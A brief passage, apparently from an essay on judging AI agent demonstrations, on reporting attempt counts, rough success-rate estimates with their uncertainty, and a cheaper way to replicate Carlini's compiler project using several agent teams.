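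| The model, scaffold, settings, time and cost | A user with a smaller budget or another scaffold may get worse results |

A success chosen for a demonstration is still informative if the tester reports the number of attempts. If an agent first succeeded on its fifth try, 20% is a reasonable first estimate of its success rate on that task. That estimate is rough, since even two successes in ten planned runs are compatible with any rate from about 3% to 56%.

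More runs would narrow that range, but repeating Carlini's project ten times would cost about $200,000. It would be cheaper to give ten new teams of agents the same unfinished compiler, ask each to add the same missing feature, and count how many succeed.
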